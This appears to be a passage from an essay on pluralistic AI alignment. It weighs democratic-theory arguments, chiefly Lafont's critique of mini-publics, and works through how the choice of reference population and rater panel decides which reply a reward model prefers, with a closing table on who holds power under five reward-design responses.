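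Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, rejects all binding mini-publics. Their supporters claim that the group mirrors the people and that discussion filters out ignorance and prejudice. Lafont argues that these claims undermine each other. Once discussion has changed the participants' minds, they no longer think as the public does. If they are entitled to decide because they judge better, then their resemblance to the public is no longer the reason, and a panel of experts or foreigners might judge better still.

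A mini-public's resemblance to the public also doesn't give every citizen reason to trust it to reach the conclusion they would have reached, because a panel that mirrors a divided public is itself divided. In the running example, 50.75% of a perfect sample would favour Y, and the 49.25% of people who prefer X would have no reason to think that this majority was like them.

This argument doesn't show that representative raters are pointless, because Lafont compares mini-publics with a whole citizenry deciding for itself, while the usual alternative in reward design is a decision by company staff. Supporters can also defend a random panel on the grounds that everyone had an equal chance of joining it, a defence that applies even to people who disagree with the outcome. But it requires that those people had a real chance of selection. Most members of Sana and colleagues' sortition panel lived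 outside the US. The panel might provide evidence about American preferences, but it could hardly exercise authority over Americans.

People's trust in a panel seems to depend on whether its members resemble them. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of research responding to Lafont's book of the same name, describes a study confirming that people trust mini-publics because the members are ordinary citizens like them. But *Mini-Publics' (Lack of) Representativeness and Legitimacy Beliefs* notes that mini-publics often contain too many older, male and highly educated people. They can therefore attract more trust than their composition deserves. A company that advertises "representative" raters could benefit from the same mistake, which is a reason to publish the raters' demographics.

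Lafont supports a different use of mini-publics, to challenge a majority. If a representative group changes its mind after hearing a minority's case, the minority has evidence that others should reconsider. When a group objects to how a reward treats some topic, a random panel could hear the objection, and the developer would have to answer the panel's findings in public.

### Choosing the reference population

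Every weighting method needs target shares, and no formula can determine them. In the example, if group A is a share $a$ of the reference population, support for X is $0.30 + 0.35a$, so X wins when $a$ exceeds about 57%. The shares below are invented for illustration, except in the citizens' row.

| Reference population | Group A's share | Support for X | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's users | 70% | 54.5% | X |
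| Citizens of the country | 55% | 49.25% | Y |
| Everyone the replies affect | 60% | 51% | X |
| The world | 25% | 38.75% | Y |

Nobody's opinion changes from row to row. Whoever chooses the row chooses the reply.

Counting only users makes sense because they receive the replies, but it ignores people who can't afford the product or gave it up because it served them badly. A reward fitted to the remaining users might then drive away more people like them. A country's citizens share laws and institutions through which they can hold a company to account, but most large chatbots operate in many countries. Counting everyone affected would include people who never use the system but whom its replies demean or mislead others about. The designer can't list everyone affected in advance, because who is affected depends partly on how the system behaves. Counting everyone in the world treats people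 equally but would let outsiders settle local questions.

Looking for values that everyone shares doesn't avoid the choice of whose preferences count. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks quickly as more people are included. If each person accepted 99% of replies and their objections were unrelated, 1,000 people would all accept only about 0.004% of replies. Real objections overlap more than this, but a whole population would still agree on very few replies.

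A vote can't settle whose preferences count either, because someone must first decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. It is also an example of Steingrüber and Baum's worry about rules that a democratic procedure can't justify for itself.

In an experiment in Rachel Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, the choice of jurors often mattered more than the voting rule. Freedman simulated jurors with values typical of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had them vote on replies about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. In seven of nine cases, a jury from a single century chose the same reply under all four voting rules, but on most questions juries from different centuries chose different replies. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, so the experiment illustrates the effect but does not measure it.

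A reference population's answers also reflect its values only at the time they were collected. If values change by at most $\delta$ between rounds of data collection and a jury draws equally on the last $\omega$ rounds, Freedman proves that using old answers moves the jury at most $(\omega - 1)\delta/2$ away from current values. With five rounds, that is twice the maximum change between rounds. This bound does not apply if the developer never collects new answers.

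Different populations can decide different questions. Coyne advises separating different kinds of judgement, which suggests asking a company's users how long replies should be, a country's citizens about its political controversies, and the people a reply describes whether it demeans them. Someone still has to choose the population for each question, but each choice is narrow enough for outsiders to understand and dispute.

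### How the five responses distribute power

| Response | Who decides | Is the decision visible? | Can affected people contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The designer chooses the population and questions, and a sample answers | If the designer publishes the sample and the size of the corrections | Yes, by collecting new answers that show a remaining error |
| Reweighting | Whoever sets the target shares | Easily, because the weights are a short list of numbers | Groups can dispute their share, but individuals can't trace its effect on a reply |
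| Group-conditioned reward | The designer defines the groups, and the user or the system assigns membership | Often not, because each user sees only one version | Only if users can see and change their group |
| Distributional reward model | People's answers set the shares, and the designer sets the rule for using them | If the designer publishes both | Yes, and outsiders can recalculate the result for another population |
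| Declining to predict | The user, when the system asks; otherwise whoever writes the rule | To the user when asked, and to others if the rule is public | Users can give a different answer, but a rule needs a route for appeals |

Asking the user is the only one of these options that lets the person affected decide, so it needs no theory of representation. It works for matters that mainly concern that user, such as which of two acceptable kinds of advice they want. It can't settle whether a chatbot should write propaganda about their neighbours, because the neighbours have a stake and are not in the conversation.

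For decisions that affect other people, publishing how preferences differ between demographic groups makes a reward easier to challenge, but the designer still decides whose preferences count. Reweighting can give groups equal influence over the data, but if the company may discard the result, the raters only inform its decision. To claim public authority for a reward, a developer would have to name the reference population and the voting rule before seeing the answers, and then train on the result even when its own staff would have chosen differently.
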